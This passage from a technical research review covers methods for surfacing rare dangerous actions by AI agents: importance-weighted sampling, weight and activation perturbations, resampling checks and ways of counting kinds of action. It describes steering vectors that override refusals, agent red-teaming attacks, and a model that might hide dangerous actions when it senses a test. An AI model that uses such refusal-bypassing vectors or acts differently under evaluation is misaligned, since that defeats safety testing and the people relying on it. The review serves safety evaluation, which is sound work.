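Judge errors matter especially when rates are this small. If the judge flags one harmless answer out of 1,000, and that answer has a weight of 1, it adds 0.001 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times a true rate of one in a million. A harmless refusal could easily have a weight above 1, because steering makes refusals less common. A developer should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the estimate.

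Steering only the first tokens suits the single-turn answers in this experiment, because the start of a chat model's answer often determines whether it refuses. An agent may make the relevant decision after fifty tool calls, so a developer would have to steer it around that point. The weight would then contain ratios only from the steered tokens, however long the rollout was.

### Changes to logits, activations and weights

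Yang and colleagues call their method iterative unalignment. It adjusts the model's weights to make a chosen event common, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. To avoid confusion, "model weights" below means the learned numbers inside the model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The perturbed model writes a batch of 128 texts.
2. A differentiable score measures how strongly the model favours the event. If the event is the appearance of a particular word, the score is the average log-probability of that word across all positions, so it is informative even if the word never appears.
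3. A penalty measures how far the perturbed model's token probabilities are from the base model's at every position.
4. Gradient ascent changes the model weights to raise the score minus λ times the penalty. If the importance weights are too uneven, λ goes up for the next round.

After 300 rounds, the perturbed model writes new texts, and their importance weights give the estimate. In the main tests, the researchers used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and estimated how often a given token would appear in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". They could calculate this rate accurately by adding up the token's probability at each position of about a million ordinary texts, much as a developer can read a dangerous tool's probability without waiting for the agent to use it.

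The table shows five target tokens in texts of ten tokens.

| Rate under the base model | Hit rate under the perturbed model | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.0% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.7% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31.1% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 34.5% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26.4% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The hit rate is almost useless for estimating the true rate. The perturbed models wrote the rarest of these tokens in 26.4% of texts, but wrote a token about 800 times as common in only 16.7%. Estimates using the importance weights were within a factor of two of the true rate for all five tokens.

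The researchers also tried two simpler perturbations with the same training objective. One added a single vector to the logits at every position, which makes some tokens more likely regardless of context. The other added the same vector to the activations at every layer and token. Changing the model weights worked best, and its advantage grew as the researchers required more accurate estimates.

For tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, the version that changed model weights needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of attempts, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the version that changed weights took about 37 minutes on one GPU, compared with more than 24 days for ordinary sampling. The researchers also searched for the logit and activation vectors without gradients, by trying many random vectors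 and moving toward the best ones, but this gave no measurable gain over ordinary sampling at this length.

The ranking was similar for profane texts, which the researchers identified with a simple classifier. For ten-token texts from Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters), changing the model weights cut the number of samples needed from about 47,000 to 384. When the researchers required greater accuracy, the logit vector did worse than ordinary sampling. The activation vector also lost its advantage at the greater accuracy with GPT-2 and 50-token texts.

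The comparison used one vector for all layers, so it is only weak evidence against steering vectors in general. Angell and colleagues, and Mack and Turner in their search for latent behaviours, chose layers or directions more carefully. The comparison does suggest that a perturbation needs to vary with the context to make an event much more common without making the text unnatural.

Events that needed several tokens were harder. The method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples when three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, but only up to 196 times fewer when they could appear in any order, because the perturbed model had to cover more routes. Including the computing used for training, these gains shrank to factors of 35 and 11. A dangerous action by an agent usually has many routes too, and they are much longer than ten tokens. Training can also use more computing than it saves. For an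 event with a rate of one in 400, the method used about 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling.

The method also needs a suitable score for the event. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary part of a dangerous action, such as the delete command, even if the full event also requires the agent to gain permissions first. In a preliminary test with single words, errors grew as the score matched the event less closely.

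### Would the base model get there itself?

Two rollouts with the same score can differ in how the base model reacts to them. The best evidence is the insertion experiment from the blackmail study. Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere hardly changed the final decision, while sentences resampled from the model at the same point had large effects.

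Foreign sentences also more often had no visible effect on the text around them. In the blackmail scenario, this was true of 11.4% of the resampled sentences and 24.5% to 27.6% of the foreign ones. In the whistleblowing scenario, the figures were 7.1% for resampled sentences and 14.0% to 25.7% for foreign ones. The overall pattern was similar when the researchers chose the insertion points at random.

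An AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities also wrote sentences, but these had less effect than resampled ones. A sentence can score well without influencing the decision, so scoring cannot replace letting the base model continue.

This result warrants caution. A model can express doubt on its own only where it has some tendency to doubt, so the resampled sentences may have come when the plan was already weak. They may also have been more specific. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" fits almost anywhere, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it. The contrast was less clear in mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences had no local effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones.

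A developer can use the same idea to test an action found with a perturbation:

1. Cut the rollout just before the action and restore the files and programs to their state at that point.
2. Remove the perturbation and have the base model read the text again from the beginning. Activations stored during the perturbed run could otherwise carry the disturbance forward.
3. Generate perhaps 100 continuations and count how many contain the action.
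4. Repeat with earlier cuts until the action becomes rare again.
5. Score the text before the earliest cut from which the base model still often takes the action.

Suppose the perturbed agent wrongly writes that a database is only a test copy, and then deletes it. If the base model deletes the database in 60 of 100 continuations after reading that sentence, the mistake often leads to deletion even without further perturbation. The developer then needs to know how often the base model would make the mistake without the perturbation. If the base model deletes the database in none of the 100 continuations, the deletion probably depended mostly on the perturbation, although the base model's true deletion rate after that sentence could still be as high as 3%.

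A high share is not enough on its own, because a model will often continue text it would never have started. Steering the first tokens, as described above, relies on this tendency. Step 5 is therefore needed even when the base model readily completes the action.

### Models that notice the perturbation

A perturbed agent may also behave differently because it can detect the perturbation. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues showed models two sentences and perturbed the models' activations while they read one of them. The perturbation was either random noise or dropout, which sets some activations to zero at random. They then asked the models which sentence had been perturbed. At suitable strengths, models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families picked the right one at least about 80% of the time, and two Qwen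 models were always right.

A disturbed sentence might attract the model's attention so that the model names it whatever the question. To test this, the researchers asked easy questions about the sentences' topics instead. Within a range of disturbance strengths, the models answered these correctly more than 95% of the time and could still find the disturbed sentence.

Recognising the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing this without examples. It preferred the answer "dropout" in nearly all cases, but the share of noisy sentences it correctly called "noise" rose from 4.3% to 15.5% as the noise grew stronger. When the researchers called the two options "masking" and "jitter", it recognised the noise up to 89.6% of the time. Unrelated pairs of labels did not produce this pattern. With nine labelled pairs of examples in the prompt, it averaged over 70% accuracy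 on the original labels.

The evidence on steering vectors is more disputed. Fornasiere and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and an open Qwen model could sometimes identify the concept behind a steering vector in their activations. Other researchers question whether the models really recognized the concept. A vector that represents dogs, for example, makes a model more likely to mention dogs, so the model may give the right answer without detecting anything unusual. Random noise represents no concept, so this explanation fits the noise results less well.

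In the noise experiment, the models were told that there was a disturbance and given a choice of answers. The experiment did not test whether an agent would notice noise without being asked, or whether noticing would change its actions. An agent that took a disturbance as a sign of a test might become more careful, which would hide a dangerous action, or less careful, which would produce a false alarm. The results also show that noise in one sentence can influence what a model writes later, so the base model should reread the text before continuing.

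### Checking each kind of perturbation

The problems in checking whether an action is realistic depend on the perturbation. Raising the temperature doesn't change the agent's activations directly, but the agent then reads any unlikely tokens it sampled. If the temperature is raised only at a single deciding step, there is only one such token to examine, and the base model writes everything after it. With a uniform temperature, the sample weights become uneven and unlikely tokens accumulate, so a developer may not be able to tell which of them led to the action.

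If the developer forces a tool call, the importance weight is the call's probability under the base model. In the 200-token example, this weight is 0.001, and weighting the coherent hits by it still gives the correct base rate. The developer can then continue the run with the base model to see whether the agent would follow the call with further damage or try to undo it.

Weighted ensembles and branching from the base model's own text need no correction for altered token probabilities, though the developer must still account for the copies. Choosing among the base model's own sentences could produce a line of thought that is extremely rare without selection, even though every sentence looks natural and the base model might readily continue from the last one. If a developer picks the most dangerous of twenty sentences at each of six steps, selection could make the resulting line of thought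 up to 64 million times as common.

Random noise and steering vectors usually act at every token, so their ratios multiply over the whole rollout. Noise in the model weights has the same effect. A developer can limit this by adding a vector only around one tool call. If the vector left a strange sentence in the agent's reasoning, the score will reflect it. If it changed only the choice of tool, the base model will probably return to its usual choice when the developer cuts the text just before the call and lets the base model continue.

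With a set of 512 unsupervised steering vectors, one vector may often lead to an action that another produces only rarely. If the developer samples that action under the second vector and uses only that vector's probability for q, the rollout may get an enormous weight. It is safer to use the rollout's average probability under all 512 vectors, provided that the developer samples from them equally often. This takes 512 scoring passes for each hit, so it is practical mainly for short continuations.

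Scoring is even simpler for a targeted latent adversarial search. The developer has already written down the bad answer, so the base model can score it at that point without any search. The resulting probability is for one exact command. It is a lower limit on the action's rate there, because many other commands could do the same thing. The search is more informative if it also produces actions the developer did not write down.

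Removing the perturbation is an especially clear test when it acted only on the prompt. The prompt's text never changed, so processing it again without the perturbation fully restores the original situation. If the action then disappears, it depended on a change in how the model processed the prompt. This may be what one would expect if attacks on activations are unnaturally strong.

### When an improbable rollout still matters

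A very small probability applies only to the situation in which the developer measured it. In the paraphrasing experiment by Angell and colleagues, ordinary rewordings raised some probabilities by several orders of magnitude. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the worst rewording raised it to 0.0015.

The researchers tested whether the rewordings with the highest estimates were more dangerous. For 100 requests, they drew 100 new samples from the unperturbed models with the original wording and with the worst rewording. The table shows how many requests received at least one harmful answer.

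| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The fresh samples show that the high estimates were not just the result of picking the highest of 25 by chance. They also show why a developer shouldn't discard an action just because it is improbable in one context. An agent's context can vary in many more ways than a single chat request, because it also contains files, tool results and earlier decisions. But the experiment covered only harmful requests in single-turn chat, and it does not show that any given improbable action will become common in another context.

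Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request could fall into both groups, which made the task easier than predicting risk for entirely new requests.

An unnatural change to activations can also resemble a change that a different input would cause. To measure how often this happens, a developer would need to know which activations real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu try to estimate this in transformers of one to four layers. Their method starts with activations from ordinary inputs and moves them in stages toward a region where the model would choose a particular token. At each stage, it discards the activations furthest from that region, copies the rest, and shifts the copies slightly while keeping them close to a fitted model of typical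 activations. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the estimated probability of that token.

With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, this method outperformed the strongest earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it in the two-layer model. Its accuracy depends on the fitted model of typical activations, which would be much harder to build for an agent that reads long files and tool results. It also measures variation across inputs when the model always chooses its most likely token, so it does not show how often an agent acts differently in repeated runs of one task.

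If a perturbed agent deletes a database, a more practical follow-up is to write 25 ordinary variations of the task, changing the user's request, the file names or the tool results, and estimate the probability of deletion in each. An action with a rate of 10⁻¹² in the original task is worth investigating if its rate reaches one in a thousand in a situation that real users might create. The developer should then run the unperturbed agent in that situation a few thousand times, because ordinary sampling is enough to find an action at that rate.

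## How varied the actions found are

If a perturbed agent deletes the same database a hundred times, the developer has learned about only one danger, however realistic each deletion is. The developer still doesn't know whether the agent might also leak customer records or make an unapproved payment. To measure diversity, a developer needs a rule for deciding when two rollouts contain the same kind of action.

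### Counting kinds

*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two written answers as different only if someone who has read one would benefit from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. The benchmark groups a model's answers by this rule and counts the groups.

A natural way to judge whether two dangerous actions are different is to ask whether a developer who had fixed the problem behind one would still need to fix the other. The developer can sort rollouts by the tool the agent used, what it used the tool on, and the consequence. The table shows two invented batches, in which no two rollouts have the same wording.

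| Tool | Target | Consequence | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Customer database | Data lost | 100 | 8 |
| Shell | Access settings | Private files become public | 0 | 5 |
| Email | Outside address | Customer records leak | 0 | 4 |
| Payments | Supplier | Money leaves without approval | 0 | 2 |
| Code repository | Live version | Untested code reaches users | 0 | 1 |
| **Rollouts** | | | **100** | **20** |
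| **Kinds of action** | | | **1** | **5** |

Batch A has five times as many rollouts but only one kind of action. To measure how evenly the hits spread over the kinds, the developer can compute an effective number of kinds,

D = exp( −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ )

where pₖ is the share of hits that belong to kind k. D is 1 for Batch A and 4.1 for Batch B. If 16 of Batch B's rollouts had deleted the database and the other four kinds had appeared once each, D would fall to 2.2. A related measure, the Vendi score, starts from the similarity of each pair of rollouts, so it needs no list of kinds. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) uses it to estimate how many distinct ways a simulated rodent moves.

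A low D isn't always bad, because even a single unapproved payment is worth knowing about. The number of kinds that appear only once helps show whether a search is finished. Dividing it by the number of hits gives the standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next hit will be a new kind. This is 1 in 20 for Batch B and 4 in 20 for the less even version, so the second search probably has more left to find.

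The number of different kinds of action depends on how finely the developer sorts them. Batch B has four kinds if they are sorted by tool alone, while Batch A could have 100 if they are sorted by exact command. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), which automatically rewrites the program around an agent's model, the count of distinct programs fell from 112 to 9 as the threshold for calling two programs duplicates rose from 0.001 to 0.05.

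Measuring diversity by counting unique full sequences of tool calls is especially likely to exaggerate it. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for generating safety tests for agents, uses this measure. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which attacks personal agents connected to several online services, reports 190 distinct planned paths among 192 successful attacks. But its attacks used 13.1 different tools on average, and two paths that long will seldom match exactly, even if both exploit the same weakness. The paper cautions that its measures of tool use do not count distinct causes of failure.

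Counting the kinds of action a search found also doesn't show which kinds it missed. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) addresses this by measuring how much of the space of unsafe tool-call outcomes a set of tests covers. Its scenarios use harmless or ambiguous requests, so they resemble rare actions in ordinary use more closely than deliberate attacks do.

### What temperature adds

Raising the temperature mostly varies wording, and studies that measure variety in content find small or uneven gains. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 990 ideas generated at temperature 1 fell into 22 categories, compared with 23 categories for 990 ideas generated at 1.5. At temperature 2, the text was often too garbled to categorise. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that when models talked to one another, variety of meaning did not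 consistently rise with temperature. Two of the models varied more between runs at temperature 0 than at some higher settings.

How much temperature increases variety also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts functionally different answers to the same prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average count from 1.25 to 2.55 in one task category, but only from 1.02 to 1.13 in another.

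Some evidence suggests that temperature also changes agents' actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compares repeated runs of clinical agents at a temperature near 0 and at 0.7. An agent built on Llama placed medical orders at both temperatures in 20 groups of runs. Ten of these groups were inconsistent only at 0.7, and none were inconsistent only near 0. But some differences between runs were formatting errors rather than different decisions. In three groups, an agent built on Qwen placed a referral in four runs out of five, and in the fifth it wrote a command that the program could not parse. Counting the missing referral as a new kind of action would overstate how varied the agent's actions were.

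Reasoning before acting may reduce variety. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) had versions of Qwen3-8B play four variants of tic-tac-toe and sampled eight moves from each of 200 positions per game. Letting the model reason first lowered action entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making its moves more accurate. They suggest that a model starts with a weak preference and strengthens it as it reasons. If agents do the same, randomness in a long chain of thought could produce many arguments for the same action, much as it did in the two-button game.

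Agents trained on one best move per position, with reasoning, almost always chose the same move in a given position, even when several were equally good. Training on all the best moves preserved more variety. Two agents that perform equally well may therefore differ in how many kinds of action a developer can find by sampling.

### Limits of branching and targeted search

Branching reaches only actions that are possible from the rollout so far. If an agent has already decided that a folder contains old test data, every branch starts from that mistake. The branches may include several ways of deleting the folder, but probably few unapproved payments. Starting more rollouts from the beginning would make the actions more varied, but would leave fewer branches for each rollout.

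An agent can reach more states by choosing between complete actions. Gurjar and colleagues had an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B draw from a list of candidate actions, and it visited more than twice as many distinct states in two sets of text games as it did with ordinary prompting. In TextWorld, the agent repeated an action in the same state 185 times with their method, compared with more than 600 times with each prompting method. New states could give an agent new opportunities for dangerous actions, but the researchers did not look for such actions.

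A targeted latent adversarial search can find only the outcomes its developer specifies, so ten target commands yield at most about ten kinds of action. The search may still reveal an unexpected situation in which the agent is easy to push toward one of those actions, or an unexpected next step by the agent. An untargeted search has no such limit, but many of its outputs may be invalid commands.

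### Different vectors with the same effect

Unsupervised steering vectors can surprise the developer, as the Minecraft vector did, but different vectors can also produce the same behavior, even when they are at right angles. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, and the model writes computer code whenever their sum is high enough. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the sum by the same amount, so either can make the model write code.

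*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts with an unsupervised vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer with code, even when asked how to build a bomb. The author then trained new vectors to cause the same average activations at layer 16, keeping each one at right angles to all the others. More than 800 of them made the model write code, though later ones more often led to refusals or ordinary harmful answers.

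This search was designed to find copies, so it shows that hundreds can exist but not that an ordinary search would find them. The copies were also much longer than the original, whose length was 7. When the author shortened some of them to that length, the model refused as usual.

The copies seem to produce the same behaviour in more than one way. If each contained the same small push along a single "code" direction, averaging them would preserve that push, but the average of the first 20 made the model refuse. A shared push would help explain the vectors' length, because 800 vectors of equal length at right angles to each other can have equal pushes along one direction only if each is at least 28 times as long as its push. The author also found far fewer close copies of a vector that made the model answer as an alien species, so the amount of repetition may depend on the behaviour.

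Deep causal transcoding provides better evidence of how much the results of an ordinary search repeat. Of 512 vectors trained on eight harmful requests to Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 240 passed a threshold for making the model start its answer with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". The researcher judged that each of the 240 overcame refusals, with slight variations in the answers. None of the vectors was a combination of the others, but they were not at right angles. Their average similarity was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of that size would score about 0.01.

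Nearly half of the vectors therefore produced roughly the same kind of change. The training requests may have encouraged this, because complying is the obvious alternative to refusing. The vectors might be more varied at a tool call with several plausible next actions.

### When a different direction matters

The same problem appears with refusal vectors computed from examples. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different types of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to unsafe requests, missing information and tasks the model cannot do. Several pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, but adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a policy statement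 or a request for clarification. For an agent, asking for clarification and refusing outright are different actions, so a developer might count them as two kinds of action rather than two styles of refusal.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) likewise found several directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well, but even combinations of five directions did not capture all the ways of steering refusals in general contexts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere, because later layers may combine their effects.

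Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical explanation. For small changes, a vector v changes the model's logits by Jv, where J is a matrix. If another vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Models have many such directions, so infinitely many vectors can do the same thing.

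Their experiments on two models are less convincing than the algebra. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and found negligible differences, but a random vector that short would probably have little effect. They also computed vectors for each trait by two methods and found similar effects, even for a pair of sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions. That could mean both vectors work, or that neither changed the sentiment much.

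Different directions can also have different effects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) identifies two directions in Gemma-2-9B that are 75 degrees apart. Removing one mainly reduced refusals of harmful requests, while removing the other mainly reduced refusals of questions about the model itself. Joad and colleagues also saw a difference when they removed a direction instead of adding one. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped refusing most unsafe requests but still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories.

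Two orthogonal vectors can produce the same kind of action, and two vectors less than 90 degrees apart can produce different kinds. Counting the kinds of action a set of vectors produces requires running the agent with each vector and sorting its actions by kind.

### Twenty adapters

A researcher tested a different way of searching for variety by training 20 adapters, which are small sets of weight changes, on a Qwen model. The training pushed the model's token probabilities away from their original values, but also rewarded confident predictions because the first attempts produced gibberish. It did not reward the adapters for differing from one another, so several could have learned the same behaviour.

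The researcher then computed a steering vector from each adapter by averaging the adapter's changes to the activations, and tested whether the vector had the same effect. For each adapter and its vector, another model compared the answers they produced to 96 new prompts with the original model's answers and summarized the changes. The summaries for the adapter and its vector matched closely for five of the 20 adapters. One of those five vectors made the model ask follow-up questions, and others made it preach or show more empathy.

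The five-in-20 figure measures how often a single vector could reproduce an adapter's behaviour, not how many different behaviours the search found. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector did not. A developer who kept only the five clean vectors would have missed this behaviour, probably the most worrying one the researcher described. All the behaviours described were changes in conversational style, so they are weak evidence of how varied an agent's actions would be.

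### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run temperature, steering and adversarial search on the same agent and counted how many kinds of action each finds. The closest is the two-button experiment by Rahn and colleagues, which compared temperature with a steering vector but had only two kinds of action to find and included no adversarial search.

A fair comparison would need several features:

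1. **The same tasks.** Every method starts from the same saved files and text. Some tasks contain a planted dangerous action, so that the researchers know of something each method could have found.
2. **Controls.** The researchers also run the base model without changes, and with random vectors of the same length as the learned ones.
3. **Equal compute.** The budget includes training, failed rollouts and the search for deciding steps. Training 512 vectors for ten rounds takes about 5,000 backward passes before the agent writes a single action, and the base model should get the same budget for ordinary runs. The researchers choose settings on separate tasks.
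4. **The same judge.** The agent's own parser rejects invalid commands, and a judge who doesn't know which method produced an action decides whether it is dangerous.
5. **Kinds of action.** The researchers fix the sorting rule in advance and report results for a coarse and a fine version. They plot the number of kinds against compute and record which kinds only one method found.
6. **Base-model probability.** For each kind, the researchers report its estimated rate under the base model, using importance weights where these are reliable, and whether the base model takes the action after they remove the perturbation.

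The targeted search needs separate treatment because its results depend on the list of targets. The researchers should write the list before they see what the other methods find, and count only unlisted actions as discoveries. Otherwise, a long enough list would guarantee that the targeted search scored highest.

Until someone runs such a comparison, any ranking has to combine results from different models and tasks. In the table below, † marks an inference from calculations or from experiments on other kinds of task.

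| Method | Access needed | Needed in advance | Cost | Hit rate | Realism | Diversity | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the base model | Ordinary sampling | Nothing | Very high for rare actions | Base rate | Full | Mostly common kinds† | Yes |
| Uniform temperature | Temperature setting | Nothing | Same per run | Small gain, then a collapse† | Falls with length† | Mostly wording, some new actions | Yes, but above 1 only on harmless tasks |
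| Temperature at deciding steps | Control of each token | The deciding steps | Low once the steps are known† | High if the steps are right† | High and easy to check† | Alternatives at those steps† | No, only on mathematics |
| Branching from the base model's text | Saved text and files | Where to branch | Low per attempt late in a run† | Base rate from that point† | High, after adjusting for copies | Actions close to one rollout† | Yes, in training for ordinary tasks |
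| Steering toward uncertainty | Activations | Action entropy on sample prompts | Moderate† | Unknown for rare actions | Uncertain† | More even choice between two buttons | Yes, in a button game |
| Random noise | Activations or weights | A usable strength | Low | Usually low, higher for some hidden abilities | Uncertain† | Unmeasured | Barely, in one test with a scripted tool call |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | Activations and gradients | A prompt, layers and a length | Moderate, plus reading the outputs | One to three vectors in 100 for each planted backdoor found | Uncertain† | Surprising, with many repeats | No |
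| Targeted latent adversarial search | Activations and gradients | The bad action | Tens of passes per prompt | Very high† | Often low† | About one kind per target† | No |
| Untargeted latent adversarial search | Activations and gradients | The good action | Tens of passes per prompt | Low for coherent actions† | Often low† | Wide, but many outputs broken† | No |
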